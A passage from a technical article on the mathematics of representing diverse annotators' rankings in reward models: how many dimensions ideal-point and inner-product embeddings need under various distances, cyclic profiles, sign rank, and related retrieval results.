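With 100 annotators and 100 alternatives, this construction uses 99 dimensions instead of 100 and is less sensitive to small errors. In the regular version, the squared distances are close to 1 and evenly spaced, about 0.0004 apart. Relative to the size of the squared distances, the gaps between neighbouring alternatives are about a hundred times larger than in the first construction.

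The constructions also differ in what they require when data is added. In the simplex, a new annotator needs only a point in the right region, and the other annotators' points stay where they are. A new alternative needs another corner and therefore another dimension. In the first construction, a new annotator needs another axis. A new alternative needs only a point, although adding it shifts the ranks of the alternatives below it and may require a larger c.

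An exact embedding can reveal little about the responses and be useless for prediction. In the simplex, for example, all the responses are equally far apart, and their positions do not depend on their text. An annotator's j-th coordinate records only how much they like response j, so if they have not ranked that response, their opinions of the others do not help predict where they would put it.

### The same number for inner products

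The bound min{n, m−1} also holds for the inner-product model, and the proof is shorter. With n features, each feature can encode one annotator's ranking, and that annotator gives it weight 1 and the other features weight 0, as in the hiccup example with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Annotator i's reward for alternative j is then −rk_i(j), without a constant c. The first construction for the ideal-point model approximates this by placing annotator i's ideal point far out along axis i. Surfaces of equal distance from that point are almost flat near the alternatives, so the annotator's ranking depends almost entirely on the alternatives' positions along that axis.

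m − 1 features suffice if one alternative serves as a reference point, with all its features set to 0. Each of the others has its own feature, equal to 1 for that alternative and 0 for the rest. An annotator's weight on an alternative's feature is the reference's rank minus that alternative's rank. In the hiccup example, annotator 2 ranks the responses B, C, A. If C is the reference, this annotator's weights are −1 on A's feature and 1 on B's, so the rewards are 1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for A.

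Negative weights are necessary here. If a model allows only non-negative weights, the reference alternative can have its own feature, which brings the number of dimensions to m.

### Manhattan distance

Manhattan distance is the sum of the differences along each axis, like the length of a walk through a grid of streets. Elkind and colleagues suggest that it may suit politics, where a voter might add up their disagreements with a candidate on separate issues. The first construction fails under this distance. The distance from annotator i to alternative j is

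(c + rk_i(j)) + Σ_{k≠i} rk_k(j) = c + Σ_k rk_k(j),

which is the same for every annotator. Everyone ends up with the alternatives in order of total rank, which is the Borda order that a pooled score produces. Increasing c doesn't help. Under Euclidean distance, moving an annotator further along axis i makes a difference of one rank on that axis count for more, but under Manhattan distance it always counts for exactly one.

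Chen, Nöllenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Multidimensional Manhattan Preferences*, found a different placement in n dimensions. They count ranks from 0, so an alternative's rank is the number of alternatives that the annotator prefers to it. Annotator i is at −m on axis i and at 0 on every other axis. For alternative j, let w_j be the worst rank that anyone gives it, and let h be an annotator who gives it that rank. The coordinates of alternative j are as follows:

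- On every axis k other than h, the coordinate is rk_k(j) − w_j, which is zero or negative.
- On axis h, it is a positive number chosen so that the absolute values of all the coordinates add up to M + 2w_j, where M = nm.

The distance from the origin to alternative j is therefore M + 2w_j. Going from the origin to annotator i changes the distance only along axis i. If i is not h, the alternative is on the annotator's side of the origin, and the difference on that axis changes from w_j − rk_i(j) to m − (w_j − rk_i(j)). The total becomes

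M + 2w_j + m − 2(w_j − rk_i(j)) = M + m + 2rk_i(j).

If i is h, the alternative is on the other side of the origin, which adds m to the distance and makes it M + m + 2w_j. This is the same formula, because rk_h(j) = w_j. Each annotator's distances therefore increase by 2 for every place in their ranking.

The table shows both constructions for the five alternatives from before. The first uses c = 10, and the second uses M = 10 with the annotators at (−5, 0) and (0, −5).

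| Alternative | First construction: distance from either annotator | Second construction: position | Distance from annotator 1 | Distance from annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 15 | (−3, 13) | 15 | 21 |
| a2 | 13 | (11, −1) | 17 | 15 |
| a3 | 18 | (−2, 16) | 19 | 23 |
| a4 | 16 | (14, −2) | 21 | 17 |
| a5 | 18 | (16, −2) | 23 | 19 |

In the first construction, both annotators are nearest to a2 and can't separate a3 from a5. The second reproduces both rankings.

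Chen and colleagues also found a Manhattan embedding in m − 1 dimensions. One alternative, the pivot, is at the origin, and each of the others is on an axis of its own. In units where those others are at distance 1 from the origin, an annotator has coordinates v_j between 0 and 1. Their distance from alternative j is greater than their distance from the pivot by

(1 − v_j) − v_j = 1 − 2v_j.

The annotator therefore prefers alternative j to the pivot if v_j is above 1/2, and ranks the other alternatives by their v_j. Suitable coordinates can produce any ranking. For example, if the annotator prefers every other alternative to the pivot, all the coordinates lie between 1/2 and 1.

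### Other ways of measuring distance

The Manhattan and Euclidean distances belong to the family of p-norms, which measure the length of a vector as

‖x‖_p = (|x_1|^p + … + |x_d|^p)^(1/p).

Manhattan distance has p = 1 and Euclidean distance p = 2. As p goes to infinity, only the largest difference counts. Zeitlin and Coupette extend the theorem to every p from 1 to infinity, using the results of Chen and colleagues for p = 1.

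For n dimensions, they showed that the original construction works for every p above 1. The condition on c becomes

(c + 2)^p − (c + 1)^p > (n − 1)(m^p − 1),

which gives the earlier condition when p = 2. When p = 1, the left-hand side is 1 for every c, which is another way to see why the construction fails for Manhattan distance. As p approaches 1 from above, the required c grows exponentially in 1/(p − 1).

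| p | Size of c that is enough for every profile with n = m = 100 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 1.5 | about 4.3 billion |
| 2 | about 495,000 |
| 3 | about 5,700 |
| ∞ | 100 |

The proof for m − 1 dimensions has a gap. Zeitlin and Coupette put the alternatives at e_1, …, e_m and work in the slice where the coordinates add up to 1. For p = 2, this slice is ordinary (m−1)-dimensional space. For other values of p, distances within it are generally not p-norm distances in m − 1 coordinates.

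The pivot arrangement closes the gap for every finite p. With the pivot at the origin and each v_j between 0 and 1,

‖v − e_j‖_p^p − ‖v‖_p^p = (1 − v_j)^p − v_j^p.

This falls steadily as v_j rises and is zero at one half, so the argument for Manhattan distance still works. For p = ∞, the pivot can go at (−L, …, −L) and the other alternatives at distance L along their axes, with L much larger than any annotator's coordinates. An annotator's distance is then L − v_j from alternative j and L + max_k v_k from the pivot. If every coordinate is negative, the pivot ranks first. If the annotator's favourite instead has a positive coordinate t, the alternatives with coordinates above −t beat the pivot and those below −t lose to it. The theorem therefore holds for all p-norms.

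Zeitlin and Coupette proved that any two rankings have an exact embedding in the plane under every norm, not just p-norms. A norm is any measure of length that doubles when a vector doubles, is zero only for the zero vector and obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). For example, twice the Manhattan length plus five times the Euclidean length is a norm but not a p-norm.

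The proof places the two annotators a distance D apart, then adds the alternatives one at a time in annotator 1's order. Each new alternative goes at a distance r from annotator 1 that is less than D but greater than that of any earlier alternative. The points at distance r from annotator 1 form a closed curve, along which the distance from annotator 2 varies continuously between D − r and D + r. By the triangle inequality, the distances of all earlier alternatives from annotator 2 lie strictly between those two values. The curve therefore contains a point for every place the new alternative could take in annotator 2's ranking, whether first, last or between two others.

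With a third annotator, the new alternative has to take the right place in two rankings at once, and a point that places it correctly in annotator 2's ranking may not do so in annotator 3's. In their AAMAS 2026 paper, Zeitlin and Coupette conjecture that min{n, m−1} dimensions are still enough under every norm. They leave the general case open and expect it to require new techniques.

### Counting rankings instead of people

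Annotators with identical rankings can share a point, so n is the number of distinct rankings. If a thousand annotators rank the same nine responses but only five different rankings occur, the bound is 5 instead of 8. Exact reversals don't need another dimension either, because if one annotator is at c on an axis, someone with the opposite ranking can be at −c, provided c is large enough. Two groups with opposite rankings therefore need only one dimension, however many people are in each.

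The theorem treats every recorded ranking as correct, so annotators' errors can raise the bound. Suppose a thousand annotators share one true ranking of 50 responses, but each accidentally swaps one pair of neighbours. There are 49 such pairs, so if every possible swap occurs, the annotators record 49 distinct rankings. The bound then rises from 1 to 49, although none of the annotators disagree.

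According to Elkind and colleagues, Bogomolnaia and Laslier showed that min{n, m−1} dimensions are still enough when rankings contain ties. In the simplex, an annotator who likes two alternatives equally can have equal coordinates for them, which puts the annotator at the same distance from both.

The theorem also requires each annotator to have a complete ranking. If an annotator has compared only some of the responses and their answers are consistent, any complete ranking that agrees with those answers can be used. But no position in any number of dimensions can exactly represent an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A would have to be closer to the annotator than B, B closer than C, and C closer than A.

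Finally, both constructions choose the coordinates freely, and the first copies them from the rankings. A reward model has to compute a response's coordinates from its text, so it may be unable to produce the coordinates the proof uses, even when d is as large as the theorem requires.

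## When fewer dimensions must fail

An exact embedding in min{n, m−1} dimensions always exists, but fewer dimensions might be enough. Ruling that out requires a profile with no exact embedding in fewer dimensions. Bogomolnaia and Laslier found one by extending the majority cycle from the hiccup example to more annotators and responses.

### Cyclic profiles

In a cyclic profile, k annotators rank k responses, and each ranking is the previous one shifted by one place. The majority cycle is the case k = 3, which doesn't fit on a line because each response is some annotator's last choice. With k = 4, the profile is as follows.

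| Annotator | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

Bogomolnaia and Laslier proved that a cyclic profile of size k has no exact embedding in k−2 dimensions, so this one does not fit in a plane. Their argument, according to Elkind and colleagues, rests on the fact that k points in k−2 dimensions are always affinely dependent. This means that some weights λ_1, …, λ_k, not all zero, satisfy

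Σ_j λ_j = 0 and Σ_j λ_j z(j) = 0.

If A, B, C and D are the corners of a square, in that order, the weights are 1, −1, 1 and −1. If D is at the centre of the triangle ABC, they are 1, 1, 1 and −3. When the squared distances from an annotator at v are added up with these weights, every term that contains v cancels:

Σ_j λ_j ‖v − z(j)‖² = Σ_j λ_j ‖z(j)‖².

The right-hand side depends only on the responses, so the weighted sum is the same number K for every annotator.

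In the square, K is the squared distance to A, minus that to B, plus that to C, minus that to D. Annotator 1 must be nearer to A than to B and nearer to C than to D, so K must be negative. Annotator 2 must be nearer to B than to C and nearer to D than to A, so K must also be positive, which is a contradiction. In the triangle, K must be negative because annotator 1 ranks D last, but it must also be positive because annotator 4 ranks D first.

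The same contradiction arises for any weights. Put the k responses around a circle in their cyclic order and add up the weights while going round. The running total is back at zero after a full turn. Starting just after its lowest point, it never goes below zero, and starting just after its highest point, it never goes above zero. The cyclic profile has an annotator for each starting point. Write D_1 < … < D_k for an annotator's squared distances, in the order of their ranking, and T_1, …, T_{k−1} for the running totals in the same order. Then

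K = −Σ_r T_r (D_{r+1} − D_r).

All the differences in brackets are positive, so K is negative for the first starting point and positive for the second. The argument no longer applies in k−1 dimensions, because the responses can be the corners of a simplex, for which no such weights exist.

Removing annotators or responses from an exact embedding leaves an exact embedding of the rest. A large profile therefore has no exact embedding in a space if it contains a cyclic profile too large for that space. If d dimensions cannot reproduce a profile in the ideal-point model, d features cannot reproduce it in the inner-product model either, because for any set of weights, some distant enough ideal point gives the same ranking, as Thorburn and colleagues point out.

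### A gap of one dimension

Some cyclic profiles need at least min{n−1, m−1} dimensions. This is sometimes one fewer than the min{n, m−1} that always suffice, and whether the extra dimension is needed depends partly on ties.

If annotators may rank alternatives as equal, the threshold is exactly min{n, m−1}. Peters explains that Bogomolnaia and Laslier require an annotator who is indifferent between two alternatives to be equally far from both. Suppose one annotator likes all three hiccup responses equally and another ranks them A, B, C. The second ranking requires the responses to be at three different points, but at most two different points on a line can be equally far from the first annotator. These annotators therefore need two dimensions, which equals min{2, 3−1}. Without ties, a line is enough for any two rankings of three responses.

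For strict rankings by at least two annotators, the known results depend on the number of alternatives per annotator, as follows.

| Number of alternatives | Dimensions that the hardest strict profile needs |
|---|---|
| m ≤ n | m − 1 |
| m = n + 1 | n − 1 |
| n + 2 ≤ m < 2^n | n − 1 or n |
| m ≥ 2^n | n |

The first row has no gap because the profile can contain a cyclic profile of size m. *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* credits the second and fourth rows to Bogomolnaia and Laslier.

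The fourth row comes from a different kind of profile. One example has three annotators and eight responses, one of which serves as a reference. Each of the other seven responses is matched with a different one of the seven non-empty groups of annotators. That group prefers the response to the reference, and the remaining annotators prefer the reference. In a plane, the annotators who prefer a given response to the reference are those on its side of the line halfway between the two, so for each group, some line must separate the group from the reference and the remaining annotators. But by Radon's theorem, any four points in a plane can be divided into two sets whose convex hulls overlap. If the four points are the reference and the three annotators, the set without the reference is a group that no line can separate from the other points. The same argument works for n annotators and 2^n responses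 in n−1 dimensions.

The third row is still partly open. *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* settled the case of three annotators with a computer search. The program placed the annotators at random in a plane, added the responses one at a time wherever all three rankings allowed, and started again if it got stuck. It found an embedding for each of the 12,693,241 relevant profiles of seven responses. Three annotators' rankings of up to seven responses therefore always fit in a plane. With eight responses, they sometimes don't. For four annotators, three dimensions are always enough for five responses and sometimes too few for 16, but the paper doesn't determine the exact boundary.

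Elkind and colleagues listed the general gap as an open problem in 2022. *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues, 2025) mentions no solution in its review of earlier work. The gap is at most one dimension and arises only when there are fewer distinct rankings than alternatives, so it should rarely affect the choice of d.

### The smallest profiles that do not fit in a plane

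The smallest failures depend on the distance. Chen and colleagues found them for Manhattan distance and compared them with the Euclidean ones.

| Annotators | Fewest responses that can fail, Euclidean | Fewest responses that can fail, Manhattan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | never fail | never fail |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 4 |

Neither distance is more flexible than the other. These three rankings of six responses have an exact embedding in the plane under Euclidean distance but not under Manhattan distance:

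- A, B, C, D, E, F
- A, D, F, C, E, B
- F, E, B, C, A, D

The reverse is true for the cyclic profile of size 4. The table below gives positions in the plane and the Manhattan distances between them.

| Annotator | A at (1, 3) | B at (−3, 1) | C at (−1, −3) | D at (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at (−1, 4) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 at (−4, −1) | 9 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 at (1, −4) | 7 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 at (4, 1) | 5 | 7 | 9 | 3 |

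All four rankings are correct. With Euclidean distance, the same positions necessarily fail. Annotator 1's squared distances would be 5 to A, 13 to B, 49 to C and 41 to D, which wrongly puts D ahead of C.

Manhattan and Euclidean distance also differ in how many responses can be ranked last. *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms* (Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová, 2022) proves that in the plane under Manhattan distance, annotators can have at most four different last choices among them, however many responses there are. Euclidean distance has no such limit. If the responses lie on a circle, an annotator just off-centre, on the side opposite a response, ranks that response last. So five annotators with five different last choices can't be represented in the plane with Manhattan distance, whatever the rest of their rankings.

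### How many rankings fit

Worst cases leave open how much of the space of possible rankings a small d excludes. Once the m responses have positions, only some of the m! rankings are available to annotators. Escoffier and colleagues credit the maximum number to Bennett and Hays (1960) and report that Good and Tideman (1977) found it again:

R(m, d) = Σ_{k=m−d}^{m} |s(m, k)|.

Here |s(m, k)| is an unsigned Stirling number of the first kind, the number of ways to seat m people at k identical round tables so that no table is empty. For instance, |s(3, 2)| is 3, because any one of the three people can sit alone while the other two share a table.

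Adding the responses one at a time shows where the formula comes from. The m-th response brings m − 1 new boundaries, one with each earlier response. On the boundary between the new response and an earlier one, the two are equally far away and behave like a single response. The other boundaries therefore cut it into as many pieces as m − 1 responses produce in d − 1 dimensions. Each piece splits one region into two, so

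R(m, d) = R(m−1, d) + (m−1) R(m−1, d−1).

Three responses can have all six possible rankings in a plane, but only four rankings on a line. Four responses can therefore have at most 6 + 3 × 4 = 18 of the 24 possible rankings in a plane. Under Manhattan distance, the maximum is 19, according to Escoffier and colleagues.

For ten responses and d = 2, the sum is 1 + 45 + 870 = 916. There are 3,628,800 possible rankings.

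| d | Most rankings of ten responses that fit | Share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 916 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 10,366 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 73,639 | 2% |
| 5 | 342,964 | 9% |
| 6 | 1,066,644 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,239,344 | 62% |
| 8 | 3,265,920 | 90% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

The inner-product model allows fewer rankings for the same d because all its boundaries pass through the origin. With two features, the 45 pairs of responses give 45 lines through the origin, which cut the plane of possible weights into 90 sectors, one for each ranking. With three features, the model allows at most 1,742 rankings.

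If annotators produce more than 916 distinct rankings of ten responses, no ideal-point model in two dimensions can represent all of them. Smaller sets of rankings can also fail. The cyclic profile of size 4 has only four rankings, below the limit of 18 for four responses, yet no two-dimensional model can represent them all. Which 916 rankings a model can represent depends on where the responses are, and a fitting procedure can move the responses to fit the annotators' rankings.

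### Random profiles

Thorburn and colleagues asked how often a profile fails if each annotator's ranking is drawn independently and uniformly at random. Deciding whether a given profile fits is computationally hard in general, so they calculated how often a random profile contains a cyclic profile of size d + 2, which is enough to make it fail.

They divide the responses into groups of d + 2 and pick one cyclic profile for each group. Restricted to one group, a random ranking is equally likely to be any of the (d + 2)! possible orders. Let q be the probability that each of the d + 2 orders in the chosen cyclic profile occurs at least once among the n annotators. The groups are independent, so

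P(no exact embedding in d dimensions) ≥ 1 − (1 − q)^⌊m/(d+2)⌋.

For d = 2, a group has four responses and 24 possible orders. The profile fails if four particular orders all occur in a group, and with 100 annotators the probability of this, q, is about 94%. Ten responses contain two non-overlapping groups, so the profile fails with probability at least 99.7%. The next table gives the bound for ten responses and other values of n and d.

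| d | Minimum probability of failure, 100 annotators | Minimum probability of failure, 1,000 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 11% | over 99.99% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 18% |

The low figures understate how many of these profiles fail, because the calculation leaves out most cyclic profiles and every other cause of failure. For 100 annotators and three dimensions, counting rankings gives a much stronger result. Any placement of the ten responses chosen in advance allows at most 0.29% of rankings, so the probability that it fits 100 random annotators is at most about 10^−254. A developer can choose the placement after seeing the rankings, but a standard bound on systems of polynomials shows that the possible placements give fewer than 10^170 different sets of allowed rankings. Almost every random profile of this size therefore fails in three dimensions too.

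### How large the errors are

A profile counts as a failure even if the model gets only one pair wrong for one annotator, so the size of the error matters more than whether there is one. Thorburn and colleagues take a d-dimensional model already fitted to a profile, draw a new ranking uniformly at random, and find the closest ranking the model can represent. The error is the number of pairs on which the two rankings disagree, out of a maximum of m(m−1)/2. They prove that in some cases the average error is at least 7% of this maximum.

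The theorem assumes that the original profile contains at least as many distinct rankings as d dimensions can represent. When d = 2, that minimum is 916 for ten responses and 17,006 for 20. Thorburn and colleagues note that with fewer rankings, the model might represent every ranking in the profile, leaving no error to bound.

Their bound is also cautious because it overestimates how many rankings fit. For ten responses in a plane, their formula allows 13,122 rankings, but the exact maximum is 916. Using the exact count gives a larger minimum error. Only 1,717 rankings differ from a given one on five pairs or fewer, so at most 916 × 1,717 = 1,572,772 rankings, or 43% of the total, are within five pairs of one the model can represent. For the rest, at least 57%, the model gets at least six of the 45 pairs wrong. Averaged over all rankings, the error is at least 5.3 pairs, or 12%. The same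 calculation gives minimum average errors of 21% for one dimension, 7% for three and 4% for four. For comparison, a single pooled order gets half the pairs of a random ranking wrong on average.

### People do not rank at random

These probabilities and average errors all assume uniformly random rankings, and people's rankings of chatbot responses are unlikely to be close to uniformly random. Most annotators prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and someone who likes brevity in one answer will probably like it in another. Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge that some rankings are more likely than others in practice and that the effect on their bounds is unclear. If annotators did choose by distance in a plane, all their rankings would be among the 916 that fit, even with a million annotators.

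Uniformly random rankings are also a poor test of whether extra dimensions are worth having. If an annotator's ranking is random, a tenth response is equally likely to take any of the ten places, however they ordered the first nine. More dimensions would let the model represent more of the recorded rankings but would not help it predict where the annotator would place a new response.

A small amount of randomness is enough to rule out an exact embedding. Suppose 10,000 annotators rank ten responses, 9,900 of them by distance in a plane and the other 100 at random. There is at least a 99.7% chance that the 100 random rankings alone have no exact embedding in two dimensions, so the whole profile almost certainly has none. Yet a two-dimensional model can still reproduce 99% of the rankings perfectly. Even if it positioned the other 100 annotators without regard to their answers, it would get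 about half their pairs wrong, or 0.5% of all pairs. Failures of this kind may be common in real data. Dvořák and colleagues cite a finding that at least 91.5% of the profiles in PrefLib, a library of real rankings, do not fit in a plane.

A cyclic profile can occur without a majority cycle. A majority cycle requires more than half the voters to support each preference in it, whereas a cyclic profile of size 4 requires only four people. The 100 random annotators in the example are very likely to include four such people, even though the 100 have almost no effect on any majority. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies which suggest that majority cycles seldom occur in real elections, but this doesn't show that cyclic profiles are rare.

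The case against a small d is strongest when annotators differ in many independent ways. Knowing someone's taste for brevity would then be little help in predicting their taste for formality, caution or humour, so each taste would need its own dimension. Thorburn and colleagues conclude that closely approximating arbitrary rankings may require d to be a substantial fraction of the number of annotators or alternatives. Whether real annotators' rankings vary enough for this to apply is an empirical question that can't be answered from the number of annotators and responses.

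## Counting annotators and responses in a reward-model data set

The bound min{n, m−1} applies to a single list of m responses that every annotator ranks. A reward-model data set usually has hundreds or thousands of prompts with a few responses to each, and annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The upper bound on dimensions for such a data set is easiest to find in the inner-product model. The ideal-point model needs either the same number of dimensions or one fewer.

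### Converting one model into the other

Suppose an inner-product model with d features reproduces every annotator's strict preferences. Put each response at its feature vector φ(y), and put annotator i's ideal point at t·w_i, which is far out in the direction of their weights if t is large. The squared distance is

‖t w_i − φ(y)‖² = t²‖w_i‖² − 2t⟨w_i, φ(y)⟩ + ‖φ(y)‖².

The middle term puts the responses in the right order, as in the construction with one axis per annotator, and it outweighs the last term if t is large enough. Let G be the smallest difference in reward between two responses that an annotator compared, and L the largest difference in squared length between two such responses. Any t above L/(2G) then places every annotator nearer to the response they prefer, so the ideal-point model also needs only d dimensions.

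Conversely, an ideal-point model with d dimensions needs at most d + 1 features. The extra feature is ‖z(y)‖², as in the hiccup example. If all the responses are equally far from the origin, this feature is constant and d features are enough.

In *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors*, Chatziafratis and Indyk (2023) use the same expansion of the squared distance for a stricter problem, in which the embedding must also order distances across annotators. For example, it may have to place annotator 1 nearer to response A than annotator 2 is to response B. One dimension per annotator is still enough, and nearly that many are sometimes necessary when annotators are few compared with responses. Pairwise labels never compare one annotator's liking with another's, so a reward model does not have to order distances across annotators.

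### Many prompts, one set of weights

A reward model uses one set of weights per annotator for all prompts, so three dimensions may not be enough even if each prompt has only four responses. If each annotator could have new weights for every prompt, we could set m = 4, and three dimensions would always be enough.

Suppose a data set has two prompts, a question about hiccups and a question about history, each with a short and a long response. One annotator prefers the short response in both cases. Another prefers the short response about hiccups and the long one about history. A single feature can represent both annotators' choices on either prompt alone but not on both together, because the annotators' weights on that feature must have the same sign to agree about hiccups and opposite signs to disagree about history.

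For P prompts with k responses each, the ceiling is

min{n, P(k−1)}.

The n comes from giving each annotator a feature that records their rankings, as before. The P(k−1) comes from applying the reference-response construction to each prompt separately, which takes k−1 features per prompt. Each prompt has its own features, so one set of weights can represent all of an annotator's rankings. If the number of responses varies between prompts, P(k−1) is replaced by the sum, over all prompts, of the number of responses minus one.

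| Annotators | Prompts | Responses per prompt | P(k−1) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 4 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 300 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 4 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The ceiling in the first row is 1,000, not 3. Treating all 2,000 responses as one list happens to give the same answer, since min{1,000, 1,999} is 1,000. In the last row, though, this shortcut gives 1,999, because it counts comparisons that nobody made between responses to different prompts.

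With enough annotators, a reward model can need P(k−1) features to represent their rankings of k responses to each of P prompts. With fewer features, the feature differences between neighbouring responses in each prompt's list are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero, with weights that are not all zero. An annotator whose preferences match the signs of those weights would have to give the sum a positive reward, which is impossible because its reward is zero. Guaranteeing that such an annotator exists requires about 2^(P(k−1)−1) annotators, or 16,384 for five prompts with four responses each. The number of dimensions a real data set needs can therefore be well below P(k−1).

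### One pair per prompt

When each prompt has two responses and every annotator has compared them, the preferences form a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each prompt. An entry is +1 if the annotator prefers the first response and −1 if they prefer the second. In the inner-product model, annotator i's difference in reward on prompt p is ⟨w_i, δ_p⟩, where δ_p is the first response's feature vector minus the second's. A table of such inner products has rank at most d, and every table of rank d can be written this way. The smallest sufficient d is therefore the smallest rank of a real matrix with the same pattern of signs as the preference table, which Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) call the sign rank in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*.

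Using a stronger language model does not remove this limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) makes this point about models that predict missing facts in a database. If the last step is an inner product of d numbers, the scores have rank at most d, however powerful the network that computes those numbers. The paper also distinguishes the number of dimensions needed for every possible data set from the number needed for a particular one. The ceiling min{n, P} gives the first number for pairs, and the sign rank gives the second.

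The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose there are as many prompts as annotators, and each annotator is alone in preferring the first response to one of the prompts. The ceiling is n, but Alon and colleagues show that the sign rank is 3 for every n from 4 upwards. To see that three features are enough, spread the annotators evenly around a circle, and give each prompt the angle of its lone supporter. With weights (cos θ_i, sin θ_i, −1) and feature differences (cos θ_p, sin θ_p, c), the difference in reward is

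cos(θ_i − θ_p) − c.

If c is just below 1, this is positive only when the two angles are equal.

Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the sign rank in general, so in practice a developer has to work with bounds on it. Alon and colleagues report that it is easy to decide whether the sign rank is at most 2, but NP-hard to decide whether it is at most 3.

If the annotators give every possible pattern of answers on some set of c prompts, the sign rank is at least c. The same bound holds if they give at least one pattern from each opposite pair. With 1,000 annotators, this test can never prove that more than ten dimensions are necessary, because eleven prompts would require 1,024 annotators. The bound can also be far below the sign rank. Alon and colleagues prove that some N × N tables have no three prompts with all eight patterns, yet have a sign rank that grows almost as fast as √N.

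### Most possible tables need many dimensions

A counting argument covers the case where preferences have no pattern. A table with N annotators and N prompts has N² cells, each holding one of two signs, so there are 2^(N²) possible tables. A model with d features has Nd weights and Nd feature differences, all free to choose. The sign in each cell is the sign of a degree-2 polynomial in these 2Nd numbers.

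Chatziafratis and Indyk quote a limit, which they take from 1985 work by Alon and others, on how many sign patterns such polynomials can produce. For M polynomials of degree 2 in l variables, it is

4β(8β−1)^(l + M/β − 1),

where β can be any whole number from 1 to M. With β = 32, l = 2Nd and M = N², the limit is below 2^(16Nd + N²/4). If d is less than 3N/64, this is smaller than the number of possible tables. Most square tables therefore need at least about N/21 dimensions. For N = 1,000, a model with 46 features can represent at most one table in 2^14,000.

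Alon, Frankl and Rödl proved in 1985 that the number of latent dimensions needed is proportional to N for most N-by-N tables. Paturi and Simon (1986) sketch the counting argument behind this result in a paper on communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together.

Counting sign changes gives an upper bound on the number of features needed. If the prompts are numbered 1 to P and each annotator's answers switch between +1 and −1 at most s times in that order, s + 1 features are enough. For each annotator, some polynomial of degree at most s in the prompt number p crosses zero exactly at those switches, so its sign matches the annotator's answer at every prompt. The polynomial's coefficients can serve as the annotator's weights, and the powers 1, p, p², …, p^s as the features.

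The order of the two responses in each pair is arbitrary, so swapping them can lower the bound further. If a coin toss decides whether to swap the responses for each prompt, each annotator's row switches from one prompt to the next about half the time. With 1,000 annotators and 500 prompts, there is a positive probability that no row switches more than 291 times, so some choice of swaps achieves this. Any table of that size therefore fits in 292 dimensions, below the ceiling of 500. For large N-by-N tables, the same argument gives a bound slightly above N/2.

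The sign-change bound is much lower when disagreement has a simple pattern. If the responses to each prompt are ordered so that the majority always prefers the second one, an annotator who departs from the majority on at most ten prompts switches at most 20 times, so 21 features are enough. If each annotator prefers the first response on only one unbroken stretch of the prompts, three are enough. *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies* (Gokhale, Indyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar construction to represent any tree-shaped hierarchy in three dimensions. So if the prompts form a tree of topics and subtopics, and each annotator sides with the minority within just one branch, three features are enough for any number of prompts.

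| 1,000 annotators, 500 prompts, one pair each | Features needed |
|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | 1 |
| Each annotator joins the minority within one branch of a topic tree | at most 3 |
| Each annotator joins the minority on at most 10 prompts | at most 21 |
| Almost every possible table | at least 32 |
| Any table | at most 292 |

The same count applies to complete rankings of four responses. With 1,000 annotators and 500 prompts, almost every possible data set needs at least 78 features, and none needs more than 1,000. The figure of 78 describes data sets in which every ranking is drawn at random, so it is not an estimate for real annotators, although labeling errors make their data more random.

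Answers that follow a simple rule, like random ones, can require many dimensions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes tables built from a rule in which several conditions must all hold, and each condition can be met in any of several ways. For example, an annotator might require an answer to give a source or show its working, and also to be short or have a summary. The number of dimensions needed to represent every rule in the paper's family grows exponentially with the number of conditions. The tables also become enormous, so although the result warns that combining preferences can require many dimensions, it is not an estimate for a data set with 500 prompts.

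### Sign rank in document search

Researchers have applied the same mathematics to document search. An embedding-based search system represents each query and document as a vector of d numbers, and returns the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's. A query corresponds to an annotator, and a document to a pair of responses. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions needed to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one is either the sign rank of the relevance table or one less.

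Weller and colleagues also tested how many documents vectors of a given dimension can handle in practice. They made one query for every possible pair of documents and adjusted all the vectors directly by gradient descent, without any text. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the optimiser could no longer reach 100% accuracy. A cubic curve fitted to the results suggested a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions.

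That limit came from the training method rather than the geometry. When each query has two relevant documents, a row has at most four sign changes, so five dimensions are enough for any number of documents. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two loss functions. The number of dimensions needed grew with the number of documents under InfoNCE, the loss that Weller and colleagues used, but stayed close to five under a sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss applies the logistic function to each cell of the table separately, much as the Bradley–Terry likelihood does. A developer who fails to fit a table in d dimensions should therefore try another loss or optimiser before concluding that d is too small.

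### Requiring a margin

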